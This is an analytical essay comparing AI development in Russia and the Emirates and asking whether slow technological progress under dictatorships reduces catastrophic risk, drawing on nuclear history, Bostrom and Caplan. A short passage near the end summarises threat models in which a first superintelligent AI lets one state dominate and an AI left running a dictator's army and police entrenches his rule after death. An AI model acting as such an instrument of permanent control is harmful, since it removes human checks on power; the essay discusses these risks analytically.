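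Russia has much better schools than the Emirates. In the 2019 round of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, Russian eighth-grade pupils averaged 543 points in mathematics, sixth among 39 countries, while pupils in the Emirates averaged 473. Russian universities also won the main international programming contest for students nine times in a row, through the final held in 2021. Good teaching has not been enough to bring Russia near the AI frontier. As of late 2026, neither country makes a frontier model, and the Emirates has much better access to advanced chips.

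### The technology workers who left Russia

Many Russian programmers left the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and more followed when Putin began calling up reservists that September. In December the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were living abroad, up to 10 per cent of the IT workforce. He claimed that 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Minister* (2022).

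In an article for BioMed Central, Johannes Wachs made an independent estimate using GitHub, a website where programmers share code. He took developers he had located in Russia in 2021 and checked their profiles again in June and November 2022. By November, 11.1 per cent listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers from similar countries outside the war. The difference of about 8 percentage points is close to the minister's figure.

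Another 13.2 per cent had hidden their location. If all of them had also left, the total would be about one in four, the figure in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023). But some may have stayed in Russia and become more cautious, so one in four is probably too high. Wachs also found that the people who left had been more active, and more central to shared projects, than those who stayed. An AI laboratory depends heavily on a few hundred very good people, so losing them may have done more harm than one would expect from the number who left.

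Sources disagree on how many of the technology workers who left Russia have returned. The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024) reports the ministry's claim, but another Moscow Times article (2024) cites an estimate that more than half were still abroad. Some returned because they had run short of money, and others because Russia exempts technology workers from military service. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *russia's IT Industry Loses Personnel and Control* (2025) puts departures over three years at more than 20,000, with about 300 people returning each year. Ukraine has a reason to exaggerate the damage, but its figure for departures is about a fifth of the Russian minister's, so the two governments are probably counting different groups.

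Even by the higher estimates, most of Russia's programmers stayed, so a general shortage of trained people cannot explain why its AI is so far behind. The loss of the best programmers may be part of the reason.

### The break-up of Yandex

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, was one of the country's two leading AI developers, along with the state-controlled bank Sber. Yandex's shares traded in New York, where investors valued the company at about $30 billion in late 2021. Trading stopped within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The European Union imposed sanctions on Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, who resigned in June 2022 and condemned the war a year later.

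In July 2024 the company's Dutch parent finished selling its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion. The Russian government had insisted on a discount of at least half. The parent kept a data centre in Finland, a few smaller businesses and about 1,300 staff, and renamed itself Nebius. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy $17.4 billion of computing power from it.

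The engineers at Nebius and at the Russian Yandex had worked for the same company, but only Nebius could still legally buy Nvidia's newest chips. Nebius's success makes a lack of engineering skill a less likely explanation for Russia's position. It doesn't show that an undivided Yandex would have reached the frontier, because Nebius mainly rents out computing power.

### Russian chips and models

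Before the war, Yandex had three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, a respectable number at the time. The United States restricted chip exports to Russia in February 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there the following month. Taiwan's chip factories also stopped making processors that Russian companies had designed.

Some chips still reach Russia through other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server of that type holds eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900. That would be more than twice as many as Yandex had before the war, but far fewer than the 100,000 that the American company xAI had put into a single data centre by then.

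Sber's main models are called GigaChat. In January 2025, The Moscow Times (2025) judged GigaChat MAX roughly equivalent to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, from 2022. The newspaper based this partly on the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to ability. Sber had compared GigaChat MAX with open-weight models from Meta and Google but avoided comparing it with the strongest American models.

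Sber's recent models are better. According to IT Brief UK, Sber says GigaChat 3.5 Ultra comes close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures, but its announcement omitted a full table of results. DeepSeek released that model in December 2025 and claimed it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. If both companies are right, Sber had reached roughly the American level of August 2025, putting it well over a year behind by late 2026. Developers tend to choose flattering tests, so the real lag is probably longer.

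An outside test of the previous version gives some support to that suspicion. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), a page from a Russian-language leaderboard, ranks the model 22nd, with an overall score of 0.712 out of 1. The model did well at judging cause and effect in everyday situations, but came 70th on questions that require combining facts from several passages. It scored 0.361 on MERA's separate set of programming tasks. The ranking covers only models submitted to it, so it can't be used to estimate a lag in months, but a leading model should rank higher than 22nd in its own language.

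Yandex's results are harder to rank, because the company mostly compares its models with a few rivals on Russian-language tasks. It built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This method can save a company short of chips much computing power, but the company then depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models.

### Why Russia is behind

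Russia was behind before the war. In June 2022 Yandex published a language model with 100 billion parameters, which it had trained for 65 days on 800 chips. OpenAI had described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, two years earlier. Russia may not have fallen many more months behind since then, because its companies can copy published methods and download Chinese models.

The size of Russia's economy explains much of its lag in advanced AI. Its national output was about $2.2 trillion in 2024, similar to Canada's and Italy's. Canada and Italy are democracies that can buy American chips, and Canada employed some of the pioneers of modern AI, yet neither country has a company at the frontier. A democratic and peaceful Russia would probably have had good second-rank laboratories, as Canada and France do, and might have kept more of its best researchers.

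War and sanctions have worsened Russia's position since 2022 by driving people out, splitting Yandex and cutting off the legal supply of chips. They also led the central bank to raise its interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024, which made it very expensive for companies to borrow for data centres.

Personal rule has done some direct harm to Russian AI. Even before the war, the threat of a law against foreign ownership led Yandex to give a new foundation the power to block certain deals. The war, which Putin chose after consulting very few people, probably did the most harm. Personalist dictators start more conflicts than other leaders, so the war, and with it most of the damage since 2022, may be a result of personal rule. But Russia would probably not have led in AI anyway, so personal rule explains only why it is further behind than it could have been.

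### The Emirates' models

The Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017 and founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi in 2019. The country's first prominent model was Falcon 40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, released in May 2023. It briefly led a well-known ranking of open-weight models. TII released Falcon 180B that September, having trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. It was the largest open-weight model then available, but it was weaker than GPT-4.

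TII has since concentrated on much smaller models. Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has only 7 billion parameters. Bernama's *TII LAUNCHES FALCON REASONING* (2026), a press release, says that it often beats open models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia that are two to seven times its size. It scored 88.1 per cent on a 2024 American school mathematics competition, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. These results are impressive for a model that can run on one ordinary graphics card, but the press release's comparison leaves out frontier models.

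The university makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. K2 Think, released in September 2025, had 32 billion parameters and, like Yandex's model, was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that the model's training data included some of the test problems and that the university had compared it unfairly with rivals. A second version, released in January 2026, used a base model the university trained itself.

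K2 Think and the Arabic model Jais are evidence that the United Arab Emirates can make competent models, though some way behind the leaders. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, presents them as signs that the country can compete, but they are weaker evidence of that. The Emirati investment fund MGX also owns shares in the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though a shareholder doesn't necessarily learn how a company's models work.

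### Foreign staff

Foreigners do much of the Emirates' AI research. The university's president, Eric Xing, was born in China and came from Carnegie Mellon University. Most of his professors are also foreign, and the university attracts students from abroad with full scholarships. Peng Xiao, who runs the country's main AI company, G42, was born in China and educated in the United States. French engineers played a large part in building Falcon.

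The government can recruit these people because it has money, charges no income tax on salaries and has offered long-term residence permits since 2019. Recruiting is also faster than waiting for its own schools to improve, because a professor can move to Abu Dhabi in a few months, while a child who starts school this year will need more than twenty years to finish a doctorate.

Foreign staff can also leave quickly. Several of the people who built Falcon left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris and New York. Most foreigners in the Emirates have little prospect of citizenship, and many could go home if there were a long war.

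This kind of recruitment takes more than oil money, and it failed in Gaddafi's Libya. Unlike Libya, the Emirates has reliable electricity, working courts for business disputes and companies able to run what they buy. Its experience fits Braut-Hegghammer's view that a dictator needs a functioning state, whether or not the people running it are his own citizens.

### Data centres and export licences

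In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a campus of data centres near Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for about $30 billion. G42 answers to Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. In return for American chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

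The UAE's Stargate project is the sort people mean when they say dictators can concentrate resources. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, while American developers can wait years for a grid connection. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025. A new gas-fired plant and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project will help supply it.

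Construction has been quick. An executive of the builder, Khazna, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement. He expected to hand over capacity before the end of 2026. But in late October The National called progress on the first phase unclear and said that everything beyond it was only planned.

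The chips depend on American permission. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the first shipments had arrived by May 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out more generous terms, which took effect on 10 July:

| Buyer in the Emirates | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
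| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027, after which they must have become American companies or apply again |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Licence or special approval needed |

The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) adds that much of the software on the chips is American too. It also reports that Democratic lawmakers wanted to investigate whether an Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business had influenced the approvals. The Democrats won control of Congress in November. On 20 November President Trump threatened American companies with "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres abroad, but The Straits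 Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials.

War also threatens the campus. Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a possible target. The government now seems likely to spread the later phases over several sites, some of them underground. This would make the chips harder to destroy but less suited to large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

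### What the two countries have in common

Russia educated its people well but then lost many of the best, as Germany did in the 1930s. The Emirates has weaker schools but hired people educated by other countries. As with nuclear weapons, the supply of specialists seems to matter more than how well everyone else is educated, and a dictatorship can attract specialists or drive them away.

The comparison is much less useful for judging dictatorship itself, because both countries depend on foreign chips. The United States refuses to sell them to Russia because Russia invaded Ukraine, and sells them to the Emirates because the Emirates are a military partner that agreed to cut AI ties with China. If American officials reversed those decisions, Russia might soon have the larger data centres, without any change in how either country is governed. The Emirates therefore got their chips mainly through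 diplomacy and money.

The records of Russia and the Emirates also don't show whether a dictatorship could invent a frontier system, because neither country has the industry to make its own advanced chips and both have built models on top of Chinese models. A democracy with the Emirates' population of 11 million would face much the same limits, and would probably also have to buy American technology or do without it.

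## Whether slower development means less danger

Even if some dictatorships build dangerous technology slowly, the world is not necessarily safer. Another country may build it first, and the dictatorship can then copy it. A ruler who gets a technology late can still misuse it. Some scholars also count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe in itself, comparable to human extinction.

### The fastest builder

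Slow development in one country does not delay a dangerous technology's arrival if another country builds it first. The United States built the first atomic bomb, and American companies lead in frontier AI. If Mao's bomb had taken 19 years instead of nine, nuclear weapons would still have existed since 1945, but there would have been one fewer nuclear state for ten years, a real but limited benefit. Personalist dictatorships may not even reduce the number of nuclear states, because they seem to start more bomb projects, which could make up for finishing a smaller share of them.

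In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers whether continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He doesn't discuss slow dictatorships, but they would matter more for some of his dangers than for others:

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Whose speed matters |
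|---|---|---|
| A new technology causes a disaster that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | The first builder's |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to use a weapon | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack | That of every state able to build it |
| Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A very easy way to make a nuclear bomb | That of whoever makes the method easy |
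| Many people each do slight harm that adds up | Much worse global warming | That of all users together |

Slow development in a dictatorship does not protect against the first danger if someone else develops the technology anyway. It helps most with the second danger, because fewer states would have the weapon.

Rivals may also speed up because they don't know that a dictatorship is slow. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of disaster that would take another ten years to rule out. He thinks the project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Germany was in fact nowhere near a bomb. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this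 in late 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued.

Slowness would matter most if the first builder could dominate everyone else. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours reports that some researchers expect the first state with superintelligent AI to be able to do this. It would then be much better if a dictator came second, even by a few months. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The early history of the bomb supports him, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not take over the world. But an AI system that could improve itself might give its owner a much larger advantage in the same time.

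The danger also depends on which technologies a country delays. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, such as better ways to detect disease outbreaks. A dictator who neglects science in general but generously funds one weapons project does the opposite. Stalin's government built the bomb while suppressing genetics, a science useful to medicine and farming.

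### A world made up only of dictatorships

If there were no democracies to develop dangerous technology first, slow dictatorships might delay it for everyone. No such world has existed in modern times. Every dictatorship that built a nuclear bomb did so while there were democracies that it could learn from and had reason to fear.

Caplan thinks totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of their people's lives, have trouble growing and learning, so they have to borrow ideas from freer countries or fall dangerously behind. A single totalitarian world government would have no one to fall behind, so it could let science stagnate, and might be more stable as a result. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the world and fight one another forever. Caplan thinks such states could stagnate too, because each would only have to keep up with two other backward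 societies.

A world without democracies would probably invent things more slowly, but there is good reason to think it might still invent the bomb. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Nazi Berlin, and under Stalin, Soviet physicists worked out roughly how much uranium a bomb needed. Both groups had learned their physics from an international community that included many scientists in democracies, so their work doesn't show what dictatorships could do alone, and the delay might have been ten years or a hundred.

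Dictatorships would also still have had reason to fear each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. Rulers facing such a rival would have reason to fund weapons even if they neglected the rest of science. And even if slower science prevented dangerous inventions, it would also leave people with fewer vaccines and less warning of natural disasters.

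### Copying and inventing

A country that copies a technology can avoid much of the inventor's work and expense in trying methods that fail, as the Soviet Union did when Stalin's scientists used the stolen American bomb design.

Copying still requires a capable state. Britain sent about twenty scientists to Los Alamos during the war, and they came home knowing much about the bomb. The United States cut off most cooperation in 1946, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. The Soviet Union, which relied on spies, tested one three years earlier because Stalin gave the project more money, labour and urgency. Later copiers were slower still, and Libya bought equipment that it could not assemble. A regime too disorganised to invent a weapon may therefore be too disorganised to copy one, but a regime that only lacks original scientists may copy one successfully.

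Copying is much easier in AI when developers publish open-weight models, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A dictatorship with weak AI researchers could be running a powerful model within days of its publication. Closed models offer more protection, though China's leading companies have stayed within about a year of America's.

Such a lag matters for commercial competition and perhaps for war. It matters less if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, for example when a model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. A country that reaches that level a year late is just as dangerous from then on.

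The year could still be valuable if other people used it to prepare, but it would do little good otherwise. Bostrom gives the example of a biological technique that is hard to use at first, so only specialists in certain laboratories can misuse it. Governments could spend those first few years screening the specialists and preparing defences. A slow dictatorship gives everyone else time in the same way.

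### Countries that chose to stop

A country can also be safer because it decides not to build something it could have built. The best-known nuclear cases are a mixture of democracies and other governments:

| Country | Who decided | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Democratic governments, during the 1960s | Advanced research on a bomb |
| Switzerland | Democratic governments, by stages until 1988 | Studies and plans for a possible bomb |
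| Brazil | Elected presidents after military rule | A secret military programme |
| South Africa | A government elected by the white minority, 1989–91 | Six finished bombs |
| Libya | A personalist dictator, 2003 | Equipment, most of it unused |

Sweden probably gave up more nuclear weapons capability than any other state that never built a bomb. It had reactors, uranium and good weapons scientists, and could have built a bomb within several years. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb, and the armed forces worried that it would take money from aircraft and ships. Swedes could argue about the bomb in public, and the government put off a decision until support had faded.

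Democracy did not restrain Switzerland so directly. In 1962 Swiss voters, then all men, rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by about two to one. The government later lost interest, mainly because of cost and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and dissolved its last committee on the subject in 1988.

Brazil's military government started to improve relations with Argentina, its main rival, in 1980. Democracy then helped this change along, as elected leaders in both countries opened nuclear sites to each other and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991.

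South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme as the Cold War was closing and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where they had fought South African forces. He also wanted foreign governments to accept South Africa again. Critics suspect he did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. He told the public about the bombs only in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled them.

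Gaddafi could trade away Libya's nuclear project quickly because he did not need a parliament's consent. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions and later restored full diplomatic relations. But the project had failed for three decades, so he gave up little. His case shows that a dictator can stop a weapons project, but it is weak evidence about whether one would give up a working weapon.

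These cases moderately favor democracies, which have more often given up a bomb they were able to build. But restraint isn't a general habit of democracies, since the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel all built nuclear weapons and still have them.

### Stopping research by order

Some people think dictatorship has a safety advantage because a dictator could halt dangerous research overnight. China's treatment of the scientist He Jiankui is the usual example. In November 2018, He announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment as reckless and medically unnecessary. The authorities stopped his work within days. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). China later made it a crime to implant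 a gene-edited embryo in a person.

China responded quickly, but only after the twins were born. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade this sort of experiment, though they carried no serious penalty, and officials say they did not know what He was doing. An American magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, broke the story. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, at first praised the experiment online and then removed the article. The case is good evidence that China can punish a scientist who embarrasses it, but not that it can spot dangerous work in advance.

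Democracies can stop research too. Britain had already made it illegal to implant a gene-edited embryo, and since 2015 the US Congress has prevented regulators from considering such trials. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments that combined genes from different species, and laboratories largely observed it until scientists agreed on safety rules. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for certain experiments with dangerous viruses.

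In 2026, Americans who discuss slowing AI development often ask whether China would slow down too. The Chinese government could probably stop the country's best-known AI companies, judging by its earlier campaign against Ant Group and the tutoring industry. These AI companies also need large data centres, which would be hard to hide completely.

The Chinese Communist Party may have the power to stop AI development, but that doesn't mean it wants to. It wants to catch up with the United States, and its AI rules mostly cover what the public sees. Its best reason to stop would be fear that a system it could not control would threaten its rule. An American president might share that fear but would face more resistance from companies and courts.

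Other countries would also have to believe that China had stopped, and a dictator would find it harder to convince them than to stop the research. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Democracies also keep secrets, but their journalists, opposition politicians and employees are more likely to expose a broken promise.

### What rulers do with the technology

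The United States, a democracy, is the only state that has used nuclear weapons in war. Saddam Hussein's dictatorship, however, used chemical weapons to kill several thousand civilians in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Two nuclear bombings in 1945 are too few to compare types of government, especially since no other country then had a nuclear bomb to strike back with.

Dictators may still be more dangerous because nobody can correct their mistakes. Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and that Hitler made his defeat certain by declaring war on the United States. He blames the concentration of power and the fear that keeps subordinates from reporting bad news. An American president can also order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, so democracy provides less protection in a nuclear crisis than in most other matters.

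Fear and secrecy also cause accidents. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities eventually evacuated more than 10,000 people. The government did not admit the accident until 1989. It also lied about the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

Secrecy contributed to the disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. Specialists had noticed in 1983 that inserting the control rods into this type of reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. Nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, who shut down their reactor in the conditions that made the fault dangerous. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, two days after the explosion, and after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

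Democratic governments have also hidden nuclear accidents and contamination, including at Hanford. American intelligence officers learned of the 1957 explosion at the Soviet Mayak plant and did not tell the public. But people in a democracy can sue, publish and vote, which makes such secrets harder to keep. A dictatorship that builds slowly because its staff are afraid may therefore also build less safely.

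Caplan thinks totalitarian states are less likely to foresee disasters, but in some ways better able to deal with those they take seriously. The Soviet government moved hundreds of thousands of workers and soldiers to the Chernobyl clean-up, which few democracies could have done as quickly.

### Permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. As Porter and Gibbons explain in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Ord's definition includes worldwide oppression from which people could never recover, even if they survived. By this standard, a world dictatorship that prevented every dangerous invention could still be an existential catastrophe.

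Totalitarian states have so far been short-lived, but Caplan thinks this was not inevitable. Foreign armies removed Hitler, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. In Caplan's account, the weak point is succession. Stalin's and Mao's systems softened because their successors no longer wanted to make the sacrifices needed to maintain them, and because party leaders could see that people in freer countries lived better.

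Better surveillance would not solve that problem, because the danger to the system comes from officials who seem loyal but have private doubts. Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify such people, and about drugs that could keep a dictator alive. 80,000 Hours adds that a ruler might leave an AI system in charge of his army and police, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death. The AI could also replace many of the soldiers and officials whose support he now needs, making his winning coalition smaller than any in history.

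Caplan gave rough odds that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Taking everything into account | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
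| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan presents these numbers as guesses that make his views easier to compare with other people's. In a post on Econlib (2008), he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 per cent per century, so the two estimates are close, though their definitions of the outcome differ slightly.

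Caplan expects an isolated totalitarian state to fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove its rulers at little risk. North Korea is a problem for this part of his argument. It fell far behind economically, but it built nuclear weapons, and attacking it is now extremely risky. It has also passed power from father to son twice. A regime can apparently stay poor and isolated for a long time if it keeps up in one kind of weapon.

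The best objection to counting dictatorship as an existential catastrophe is that people can recover from it. Every past empire and dictatorship has eventually changed or fallen, whereas extinction is final. Even after the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in less than four years, the survivors rebuilt the country. A long dictatorship is therefore as bad as extinction only if it is permanent, or if life under it is worse than no life.

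### Bostrom's case for global control

Some technologies might be so dangerous that only very strong governments could protect people from them. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that five moderately skilled people could make in a year, and a single release would kill billions. In a world of eight billion people, some group would probably try. Punishment would not deter everyone, so governments would have to catch such groups before they released the weapon.

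He describes an extreme form of surveillance in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Computers would scan the recordings for signs of a dangerous act and alert human officers. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to cover every country, because one state that refused could shelter the people who destroyed everyone else. And governments might have to build it before they knew of a specific threat, since a discovery could be misused within days.

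Caplan fears that people who demand world government to prevent disasters could bring about a worse one. A world government might begin as a democracy and later become totalitarian, and no free country would remain outside it to show people a better life or offer them refuge. In correspondence, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start as a democracy, but that this would not guarantee it stayed one.

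Bostrom concedes much of this. He says that a world government would create a single point of failure, that surveillance could help despots, and that his paper does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. A reader's comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises his plan, defends him by saying he considers total surveillance necessary only if someone invents a weapon as extreme as the one in his example. That is mostly fair, but he also argues for creating the surveillance capacity in advance, and a future ruler could misuse it even if its designers meant to leave it switched off.

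Bostrom's argument gives little support to today's dictatorships. Watching citizens may stop a terrorist, but it doesn't stop a government. So far only governments have built nuclear weapons, so a world of several efficient police states would still leave the most dangerous builders in charge. Bostrom notes that stronger control at home may even have made wars between states worse, because it helped governments raise taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda.

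### Existential risk and the right to vote

Porter and Gibbons argue that existential risk weakens the case for making democracy a requirement of justice. They start from the theory of the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it or which generation they belonged to. Porter and Gibbons conclude that these people would care a great deal about preventing existential catastrophes, whenever these might happen. These people would then have some reason not to rule out a system without equal votes, if it might protect people better.

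Porter and Gibbons raise familiar doubts about democracy. Most voters know little about complicated risks, have little reason to correct their mistakes, and reward politicians for quick results, so a politician gains few votes by preparing for an asteroid that may arrive in a million years. Porter and Gibbons suggest that countries might try choosing legislators by lottery or giving better-informed citizens more influence.

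These systems would still have to protect freedom of conscience, equal opportunity and the other liberties that Rawls required, except the equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons explicitly exclude autocratic government, and they do not deny that today's democracies perform better than today's authoritarian states. They say existential risk gives people a significant reason to drop the requirement of democracy, but perhaps not a strong enough one to outweigh the reasons for keeping it.

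The obvious objection is that people who give up the vote may soon lose their other liberties, because they can no longer remove a government that breaks the rules. Porter and Gibbons would answer that nobody can know without trying, and that countries could test different systems on a small scale, such as by choosing a city council by lottery for ten years. But nobody could wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system prevents it best, so the experimenters would have to judge each one by how well it handled smaller, long-term problems. They would also need a reliable way to restore elections if the experiment went badly.
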